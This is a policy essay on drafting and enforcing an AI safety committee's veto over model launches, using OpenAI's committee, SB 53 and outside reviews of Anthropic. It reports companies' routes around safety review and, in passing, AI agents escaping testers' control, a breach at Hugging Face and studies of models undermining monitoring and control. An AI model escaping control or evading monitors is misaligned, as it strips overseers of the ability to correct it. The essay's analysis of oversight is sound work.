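Some patients are too ill to wait for approval and can't join a trial. Expanded access lets a doctor treat them with an unapproved drug, but it doesn't bypass the FDA's veto, because the FDA has to authorise the treatment. The patient must have a serious or life-threatening condition and no satisfactory alternative. The possible benefit must justify the risk, and the treatment must not interfere with the trials the drug needs for approval. The patient has to give informed consent, and an ethics board normally reviews the plan. In an emergency, the FDA can agree by telephone, but the paperwork must follow within 15 working days.

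The FDA receives more than a thousand requests to use unapproved drugs in a typical year and authorises over 99 per cent of them. A doctor has to make the case for each patient first, and the manufacturer can refuse to supply the drug, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that requests go unchecked. Manufacturers also have little reason to abuse the route, because they can generally charge only their direct costs, plus some administrative costs for larger groups. An exemption for AI previews could copy this by forbidding the company to charge for the preview or advertise it.

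In 2020, an expanded access programme gave plasma from recovered Covid-19 patients to more than 70,000 people in about five months. Many hospitals had no plasma trial to offer. But the programme had no untreated control group, so it couldn't reliably show whether plasma worked, and critics argued that it made recruitment harder for the trials that could. Each use may have met the conditions for an exception, yet together they became the main way American patients got the treatment. A cap on total patients, with a new review before raising it, would have forced someone to consider the exceptions' combined effect earlier.

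### Where the comparison breaks down

An approved drug keeps the formula tested in its phase 3 trial, and the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to change it significantly. But an AI developer may retrain a model or connect it to new tools every few weeks, so the model's test results go out of date. The FDA has faced this problem with medical devices that contain AI, and lets manufacturers submit a plan of future changes for approval. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

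Volunteers in a drug trial also agree to the risk, at least when the sponsor is honest about it. Users of an AI preview might accept an on-screen warning, but much of the harm could fall on people who never used it, so users' consent can't justify an early release the way volunteers' consent helps justify a phase 1 trial.

Finally, the FDA is outside the companies it regulates. Industry fees pay for a large part of its budget, which critics consider a conflict of interest, but a drug company can't appoint the agency's reviewers or rewrite their powers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is more like an ethics board, especially a hospital's own, whose members judge research that brings money and prestige to their institution. Companies also seem to have got past ethics boards more easily than any other part of the medical system, by hiding a trial's purpose or going to another board.

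## Which drafting rules close the routes

Benchmark lost its vote on Juniper's merger largely because the clause behind that vote didn't mention mergers. Someone drafting a safety veto can look for such omissions by testing the wording against each known route, then add words to close any route that works.

The simplest clause might be "The committee may block the release of any model." Suppose a company with this rule wants people to use its new model, Alder, before the committee reviews it.

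### Eight ways round one sentence

The company opens Alder to two million people but calls this a preview, so in its view it has released nothing. The clause is also weak because it lets the committee block a release but doesn't require the company to ask first. Loose duties are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies against 65 criteria. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who held a veto. The researchers accept that some discretion may be practical while the technology is uncertain. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance criterion would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20, so firmer wording is evidently possible.

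The drafter can fix this by turning the committee's power into a prohibition on the company and dropping the word "release". The clause becomes "The Company shall not let anyone outside the Company use a Model, for any purpose and under any label, until the Committee has approved that use in writing." Whether approval is needed now depends on who can use Alder, whatever the company calls the launch. The clause is also broader than California's definition of "deploy", which excludes access mainly for development or evaluation.

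Next, the company gets approval to test Alder on 20,000 people in New Zealand. It then releases the model in forty more countries, arguing that the committee has already approved outside use. The drafter adds a rule that an approval "covers only the version, users, functions and places that it names".

The company could also let someone else launch Alder. If a joint venture that it controls puts the model into an app, the company can say that it has not let anyone use it. Adding the words "directly or indirectly" helps, as does defining "the Company" to include every entity it controls and every contractor acting for it. The clause can't bind an independent partner that never signed it, so the company must promise not to hand over a copy until the partner has accepted the same restriction.

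Even then, the company might split the launch into two modest requests. In March it asks to share Alder with an outside research firm. In April it asks to let that firm's customers try "new research tools", without mentioning that the tools run on Alder or that the firm has three million customers. J.Crew combined its permissions in much the same way. The drafter can require the committee to treat linked steps as one by adding the clause "steps that belong to one plan, or that together produce a restricted use, count as one step".

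Nothing so far stops the company's own engineers from using Alder to build its successor. A ban on all staff use would also ban the tests the committee needs to see, so the rule has to depend on what staff use the model for. They may build and test it freely, but need approval to use it for other work. Because a test can harm outsiders, as at Hugging Face, they also need approval to run Alder with access to anything outside an isolated environment.

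The rules should define "model" to include any version that the company has retrained or given new tools or weaker safeguards, under any name. Otherwise, a company could win the committee's approval for a model called Alder in June, retrain it in July to refuse fewer requests, and sell the result as Birch without another review. The definition should also include any model trained to imitate the original, because a small model can learn much of a larger one's ability from its answers. The drafter still has to decide which original models count, or the clause would also cover spam filters. One option is the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations, if the committee can add dangerous models that fall below it.

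Suppose a company has an AI model ready to launch before its safety committee next meets. It needs the committee's approval, but its general rules may treat five days of silence as consent, or management may launch "provisionally" while members are still reviewing the model. The veto clause should forbid any use of the model while a review is pending, and count silence, a tied vote or the lack of a quorum as a refusal.

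Finally, the board could leave seats vacant until the remaining members agree, or give the committee's job to a new body led by executives. Requiring a majority of all seats, filled or vacant, keeps vacancies from reducing the number of votes needed. To prevent the replacement, the clause should say that nobody may change it, or the committee's powers, size or membership rules, without the committee's written consent. Fixed terms and the other membership safeguards are still necessary, because a committee full of management's allies could consent to anything management proposed.

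### Specific rules and a general one

Each of these repairs is a specific rule against a route that somebody has already thought of. Staff can usually tell in advance whether a specific rule applies, but a company can look for a route that the rules don't cover. A general anti-avoidance rule covers any arrangement that leads to the restricted result, including those the drafters didn't foresee.

Britain uses both kinds of rule for tax. Its general anti-abuse rule (GAAR), in the *Finance Act 2013*, covers ten taxes and levies but not VAT, according to Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel*. The rule applies only if it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement. The arrangement must also fail what ICAS's *Dirty dozen* calls the "double reasonableness" test, meaning it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course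 of action". Contrived steps and an intention to exploit a shortcoming in the law both count against the taxpayer.

The doubled wording protects taxpayers, because a scheme should survive if sensible advisers could disagree about whether it is reasonable. Tax Journal (2012) quoted Chris Davidson, who led anti-avoidance work at the tax authority, HMRC, as explaining that the question about an arrangement was "whether it can be regarded as reasonable", not whether it is reasonable.

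A test this vague needs a lot of explanation. Tax Journal (2013) counted 171 pages of main guidance and worked examples, including 41 full examples, and asked how much certainty they gave a taxpayer whose plans did not match any of the examples. Courts must take the guidance into account if an independent advisory panel has approved it (HMRC, 2020). The panel also gives opinions on individual cases, normally within 60 days of receiving the material.

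The rule has applied since July 2013, but the panel published its first opinion only in August 2017. It found that arrangements using gold bullion to reward key employees were "abnormal and contrived". Most of its later opinions also appear to have favoured HMRC, though HMRC chooses which cases to send. Goodall (2017), in *Tax panel's opinion reinforces anti-avoidance regime*, thought it too early to tell whether the rule deterred anyone. In the rule's first four years, HMRC also issued 18 public warnings about tax schemes, so it still had to deal with many schemes individually. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes the rule as a "big stick" for egregious cases that supplements the specific rules.

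A safety veto needs a stricter general rule than the UK's general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) for tax. The launch of ChatGPT would probably pass the GAAR's double reasonableness test, because sensible people could have regarded it as a small research preview. The GAAR also depends on purpose, which matters little if the public gets an unreviewed model either way. If a court wrongly applies the GAAR, the taxpayer loses money, whereas a committee that wrongly applies its clause only reviews a launch it could have ignored.

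The drafter could therefore write, "If an arrangement has the same practical effect as a restricted use, this clause applies to it, whatever its form or purpose. The Committee decides cases of doubt." A committee that judges its own reach might start to claim authority over prices or hiring, but the clause's link to restricted uses of a model should limit this risk. The committee could also copy the British panel by approving a few worked examples, such as a public hacking contest or a conference demonstration.

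### What a broad clause costs

If a broad clause requires committee approval for every model change, a company that makes 200 changes a year would have to submit 200 requests. If each takes a member three hours to review, that member needs 600 hours a year, but a part-time director who gives the committee 20 hours a month has only 240. The committee would have to delay harmless updates or approve them unread. If it got used to approving requests unread, the broad clause might be worse for safety than a narrow one.

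The company can avoid most of this work by submitting a plan of routine changes once a year, as makers of AI medical devices can do with the FDA. If the plan covers 170 of the 200 changes, each member spends 90 hours on the other 30.

The clause would also delay some safety work. For example, an outside laboratory would need the committee's approval before checking whether Alder helps people make a pathogen. An exemption could allow up to 50 named testers to use a model for 60 days on the company's own servers, without charge, if the company tells the committee the same day. Limiting the number of testers is safer than exempting anything whose "purpose" is evaluation, because a company can argue about purpose. The rule on linked steps would stop a company from running 40 such tests at once to reach 2,000 people.

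Urgent fixes need an exemption as well. If criminals find a way past Alder's safeguards on a Saturday, waiting until the committee meets on Tuesday leaves the dangerous version in use. The company should be able to make changes that only restrict what the model does or who can use it, or go back to an approved version, without waiting for the committee. Engineers can be wrong about whether a change only restricts the model, so the company should tell the committee within 24 hours and undo the change after 14 days unless the committee approves it.

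The rules also create uncertainty, especially the general one. A product team may drop a useful project because nobody can say whether it needs approval. The committee could promise a binding answer within five working days.

Partners are harder to satisfy. Exempting them would reopen the route that Microsoft took in India, so the company can only offer them more certainty. For example, the committee could promise not to withdraw an approval without new evidence of danger. Some partners will still refuse, and the company will then have to choose between the contract and the veto.

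If a clause left management no lawful way past the committee's refusal, management would have a strong reason to look for a hidden one. The full board could therefore keep the power to override the committee by a recorded vote.

### The finished clause

> 1. The Company shall not, directly or indirectly, do any of the following without the Committee's prior written approval:
>    (a) let anyone outside the Company use a Model or hold a copy of it;
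>    (b) let its own staff use a Model for any work other than building and testing it; or
>    (c) run a Model with access to anything outside an isolated test environment.
> 2. Paragraph 1 applies whatever the Company calls the Model or the use, and whatever the purpose, place or price.
> 3. "The Company" includes every entity it controls and every contractor acting for it. The Company shall not give anyone else a copy of a Model unless they have agreed in writing to obey paragraph 1 and to stop using the Model if the Committee orders it.
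> 4. "Model" means any AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations and any other AI model the Committee names. It includes every version that the Company has retrained or given new tools or weaker safeguards, and every model trained to imitate it, under any name.
> 5. An approval covers only the version, users, functions and places it names. Steps that belong to one plan, or that together produce a restricted use, count as one step.
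> 6. The Company shall not begin a use while the Committee is reviewing it. An approval needs votes from a majority of all seats, filled or vacant. Silence, a tied vote or the lack of a quorum counts as a refusal.
> 7. This clause applies to any arrangement that has the same practical effect as a restricted use, whatever its form or purpose. The Committee decides cases of doubt within five working days.
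> 8. The Company needs no separate approval for:
>    (a) tests by up to 50 named people, for up to 60 days, without charge and on the Company's own servers, if it tells the Committee the same day;
>    (b) a change that only restricts a Model or restores an approved version, if it tells the Committee within 24 hours and reverses the change after 14 days unless the Committee approves it; or
>    (c) a change within a plan the Committee has approved in the past year.
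> 9. Only the full board may overrule a refusal, by a recorded vote that names each director in favour and gives their reasons.
> 10. Nobody may change this clause, or the Committee's powers, size or membership rules, without the Committee's written consent.

The numbers are illustrative, and a company with a larger committee or safer models might choose looser ones.

### How OpenAI's memorandum compares

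The contract that requires OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) to get approval from the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is unpublished and may contain any of the words above. Outsiders can only compare the clause with the description in the 2025 memorandum.

The memorandum requires the PBC to get the nonprofit's written approval before amending its charter or bylaws, "by way of merger or otherwise", if the change would "disproportionately and adversely" affect the nonprofit's special shares. The merger wording blocks the manoeuvre that Avatex tried, but the rule protects the shares and not the SSC's right to approve launches.

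A merger probably wouldn't end the SSC's contract, because the surviving company normally takes over the old one's obligations. A sale is more dangerous, because a buyer of OpenAI's models would not have signed the contract. The nonprofit has to approve any sale of material assets and could insist that the buyer sign, but most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board.

The SSC's oversight of safety practices extends to "controlled affiliates", but the approval right covers "PBC actions relating to safety and security". The difference could matter because OpenAI names a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the provider of its most capable models in the EU. A sensible reader would count a subsidiary's launch as an action of the PBC, and paragraph 3 of the worked clause prevents anyone from arguing otherwise.

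The memorandum also describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. OpenAI (2025) described that practice in February as oversight of "major model releases", with authority to delay them. If the contract follows this description closely, a release that management considers minor may not need approval.

The nonprofit must give the state "advance notice" of material changes to the SSC's authority. Read literally, this requires no more than a letter sent the day before. The California Attorney General can treat a notice of changes to the PBC's control or mission as incomplete until it contains all the material facts, but this rule doesn't cover changes to the SSC's authority. Neither the state nor the SSC has an explicit right to refuse a change to the SSC's authority. The memorandum also applies its mission-only rule to "any successor committee",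 which suggests that the board may replace the SSC, but its description of the approval right omits those words.

| Route | Worked clause | The memorandum's public terms |
|---|---|---|
| Public preview | Needs approval | Probably needs approval, unless the contract covers only "major" releases |
| One-country test | Needs approval, which covers that country only | The same doubt, and no limit on how far an approval extends |
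| Partner's launch | The partner must accept the veto before it gets a copy | Independent partners are not covered |
| In-house use | Needs approval beyond building and testing | The SSC oversees development, but the stated halting power concerns releases |
| Renamed variant | Counts as the same model | No rule |
| Launch between meetings | Must wait | Should have to wait, but no rule on silence |
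| Emptied committee | Can't approve anything | No quorum, and notice only of changes to its authority |

OpenAI's structure prevents investors from voting out members of the SSC, because the committee belongs to the nonprofit, which has no shareholders. The PBC's shareholders can remove the PBC's own directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain.

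### Who could enforce the clause

If the clause is only a board resolution, the board can usually repeal it with another resolution, regardless of paragraph 10. Putting it in a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC would let the nonprofit sue, but the two boards could also agree to change the contract. A drafter could make the clause harder to remove by writing it into the PBC's charter and requiring someone outside the company to consent to any amendment. Not For Private Gain similarly says that OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival that gets close to AGI first would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the charter.

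State attorneys general are the most plausible outside enforcers. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, describes OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware as giving the attorneys general "additional hooks". California can take a dispute over its memorandum with OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the state's written consent. But the published terms don't make the state a party to the SSC's contract, so it might have to argue that a breach of the contract also breaches the memorandum. A drafter could avoid this by giving the attorney general an explicit right to enforce the clause.

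California has already sued OpenAI, filing its case on 16 November 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the PBC, and is based on unfair competition and public nuisance law, not on the memorandum. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has called the Hugging Face breach a potential "warning shot" and says it has since strengthened its safeguards. The state sued almost four months after the breach became public, but a safety committee needs a court order before a launch.

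Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If a company copied the veto clause into that framework, the state could penalise it for launching without approval. But the company could later remove the clause. Under OpenAI's current framework, its legal department oversees updates, the SSC receives material ones "for oversight", and the public may not see the changes until 30 days after they take effect. A $1 million fine would also be small compared with the revenue from a major launch.

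A technical lock would act faster than any court. The company could design its systems so that nobody can move a model to public servers without a digital key that the committee holds. Engineers who control those systems could probably still bypass the lock, but they would struggle to claim afterwards that they had misread the word "release".

No wording can make committee members refuse a dangerous model or make a tester recognise an alarming result. The clause also has no effect on a rival developer or a thief who copies the weights. Even paragraph 1(c) assumes that people control a model's access to outside systems, and OpenAI failed to control that access before the Hugging Face breach.

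## Whether disclosure rules expose circumvention

A company could report each year how many models its safety committee refused and how often the board overruled it. If both numbers are zero, the committee may have reviewed every model and found them all safe, or management may have launched the dangerous ones as previews that never reached the committee. The figures are the same either way, because circumvention produces no refusal or override to count.

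To detect whether a company skipped a required safety review, an outsider needs at least two records, one of the models the company made available and one of the models the committee approved.

### The records that would reveal each route

Suppose a company keeps a register of every model it has let anyone use, staff included, with dates and user numbers. This year's register has 40 entries. A separate log shows that the committee approved 31 of them and that six fell under a written exemption, which leaves three with neither. One may be a clerical error, but somebody now has to explain all three. An annual report that the committee "reviewed 31 models and refused none" would not have revealed them. Drug trial registers help outsiders in the same way, because a registered trial with no posted results is easy to spot.

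| Route | Record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, test or regional launch | Register of every model made available, with dates and user numbers | No approval, or far more users than the approval allowed |
| Partner's or affiliate's launch | List of outsiders with a copy or access, with start dates | A partner's customers get access before the committee approves |
| In-house use | The same register, including staff use | Months of heavy staff use before the first review |
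| Management exempts a model | Log of exemptions, with names and reasons | Many exemptions from one manager, just before launches |
| Fixed launch date | Dates of the announcement, the committee's papers, its approval and the launch | Papers arrive after the announcement, and approval follows within days |
| Withheld information | List of every test run, beside the list the committee received | A test that is only on the first list |
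| Changed committee | Notices of appointments, departures and changes of remit | Several departures soon after a refusal |

The system that controls access to models should generate the register automatically, with a separate entry for each retrained version. If people compiled the register by hand, a product team that sincerely considers a launch a minor update would probably leave it out.

A public register would reveal a company's unreleased models and partners to its rivals. The company could instead give the full records to a state official in confidence and publish only the totals. Rivals would learn little from totals such as "40 entries, 31 approvals, six exemptions, three unexplained", but journalists would know to ask about the exemptions and the unexplained entries.

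### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires few of these records. Mayer Brown (2025) lists what a developer's transparency report must contain, including the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include their risk assessments and any other steps they took under their published framework. The release date is the only item that also appears in the table. A company doesn't have to disclose when its committee received the papers, or whether a committee approved the model at all. An ordinary system card can serve as the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

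Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from in-house use of their models. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that they must do this every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they set. Read literally, this lets a company leave out any model it never assessed. Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a skipped review is not an incident if nothing goes wrong. The public can't obtain these incident reports under the state's public-records law. It will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027, according to ZwillGen (2025).

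The law's protection for whistleblowers may do more to expose withheld information. CalMatters (2025) reports that this protection covers employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester who notices that an alarming result is missing from the committee's file should qualify, but an account manager who knows that a partner launched early probably doesn't. The law also protects only reports about violations of the law or specific, substantial dangers to the public, so an employee who reports a skipped review is safer if the company's framework promised that review.

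Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. At OpenAI, a report that reaches the directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC) should also reach Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because the 2025 memorandum entitles him to the directors' papers.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a foundational but limited regime and questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. SB 53 mostly produces information about how dangerous a model is and very little about who decided to release it. Disclosure could do more against circumvention if the law required more information about who made that decision.

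New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The EU's Code of Practice calls for earlier disclosure. Companies that sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model, normally before the model reaches the market. They also send a framework that sets out who is responsible for overseeing the risks. The AI Office could therefore notice a launch with no report. The public might not, because signatories publish summaries only when they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

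### OpenAI's annual report on its mission

The memorandum with California requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year demonstrating progress towards OpenAI's mission. Not For Private Gain found that none had appeared by September 2026. The first was due around 28 October, a year after the restructuring. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since published it, and therefore what the company will disclose about the SSC.

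OpenAI could satisfy the requirement without mentioning the SSC by reporting grants to medical research, which also count as progress towards the mission. The coalition expects such grants to feature prominently. It has asked OpenAI to explain when and how the committee delayed models, how it learned of safety incidents, and whether it reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. These are good questions, but most concern what the committee did. A list of releases the committee did not review would be more useful for finding circumvention, and the coalition hasn't asked for one.

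The memorandum's other disclosures go to the state. OpenAI's leaders must meet the Attorney General's office regularly, but nothing about the frequency or content of the meetings is public. California gets 21 days' notice of a change in the PBC's control, so it might learn of a new owner before the public does, but it has no comparable right to be told about a preview.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

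The first public test of a published framework came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against the model misbehaving before large-scale in-house use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without the required safeguards.

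OpenAI responded in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every in-house deployment of a High model needed these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It promised to clarify this in future versions.

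In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the model had shown no such autonomy in proxy tests and that experts, including the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The spokesperson also said OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nolan also quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

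OpenAI's interpretation makes sense as a safety policy, because a model that can hack but can't pursue a plan for long is less likely to sabotage research or escape. The evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was such a model is mixed. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, but the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks.

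OpenAI also applied two standards of proof. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of ability, but for autonomy it relied on having no evidence that the model was capable enough. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards on either reading of the rule. It monitored in-house use, but only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on in-house risks.

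The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office doesn't appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex. California sued OpenAI in November, but the Attorney General's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), describes that case as a response to the company's cybersecurity incidents.

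The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published the rule, the rating, and a fairly candid note about the gap between them. But OpenAI had already decided what its rule meant, and outsiders learned of that decision at the launch. The decision was in effect an exemption, and a log of exemptions would record who made it, when, and whether anyone told the SSC.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

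Outside evaluators can check a company's public account against documents that the public can't read. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did this with Anthropic's August 2026 report on risks from its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the internal version of the section on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions.

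METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. But it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That could matter a great deal to a safety committee, which might approve in-house use on the understanding that monitors would catch a misbehaving model.

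METR's review was fairly light because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but redacted nothing, and METR says it didn't change any conclusions.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. But it kept the right to redact non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since rivals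 could copy its methods and speed up the race. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Some of the missing detail concerned a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. According to the public version, AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording may be accurate, but it conceals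 how close the estimate was to two. If a factor of two triggered a committee review, the difference between "not yet" and "possibly already" would determine whether the committee met.

These reviews also show that outsiders can examine in-house use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models, including "Model 2", which the company was using only internally in July. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use in-house, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said that no redactions mattered to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

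### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 have narrower access. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods used to align and control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

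*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so, which is valuable because readers at least learn that a question went unanswered.

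Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who thinks management has misled the SSC may therefore be reluctant to approach the team. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

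None of the four announced assessments concerns the SSC. Apollo might discover that a model misbehaved during in-house use, but it isn't scheduled to check whether anyone should have asked the committee first. OpenAI could add that task by giving one assessor the register and the committee's log for only a few days each quarter.

Government inspectors wouldn't need an AI company's invitation to evaluate its models. Three proposals in Congress would set up government evaluations of advanced models, though none was law in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which is the best prospect for checking in-house use. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so the government's own records would show if a launch lacked approval.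 The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. All three would still need a definition of "release" that covers previews.

### Secrecy and weaker promises

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Some redaction is necessary because a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help criminals do the same. But dates, user numbers and the names of committee members rarely help an attacker, so developers should find it harder to justify redacting them.

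Investigators can use a subpoena to see redacted material if the underlying record exists. They can obtain the committee's papers this way, but not an exemption log that nobody kept. California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to the Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). This was more than two months after the Hugging Face breach.

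The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer risks a fine for breaking a promise in its published framework but not for leaving that promise out. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, so companies' lawyers may now prefer vaguer claims. Three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI published its narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. The timing doesn't prove a connection, and the newer document still covers in-house models that evade oversight, the type of risk in dispute.

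Anthropic faces a similar criticism. Calvin accused it of being the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its main safety policy, and said the framework had no binding provisions on in-house use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises chief executive Dario Amodei's defence that the company needed the flexibility. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 and argued for a stronger version of it. A company that learns something new about risk needs to be able to change its rules, and a law that punished every change would keep bad rules in force.

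Legislators could leave companies that flexibility and still set minimum requirements. They could require every framework to name the body that can block a release, and every large developer to publish the annual totals from its register and review log. A company could still promise fewer safeguards, but it would have to disclose how many models went into use without a review.
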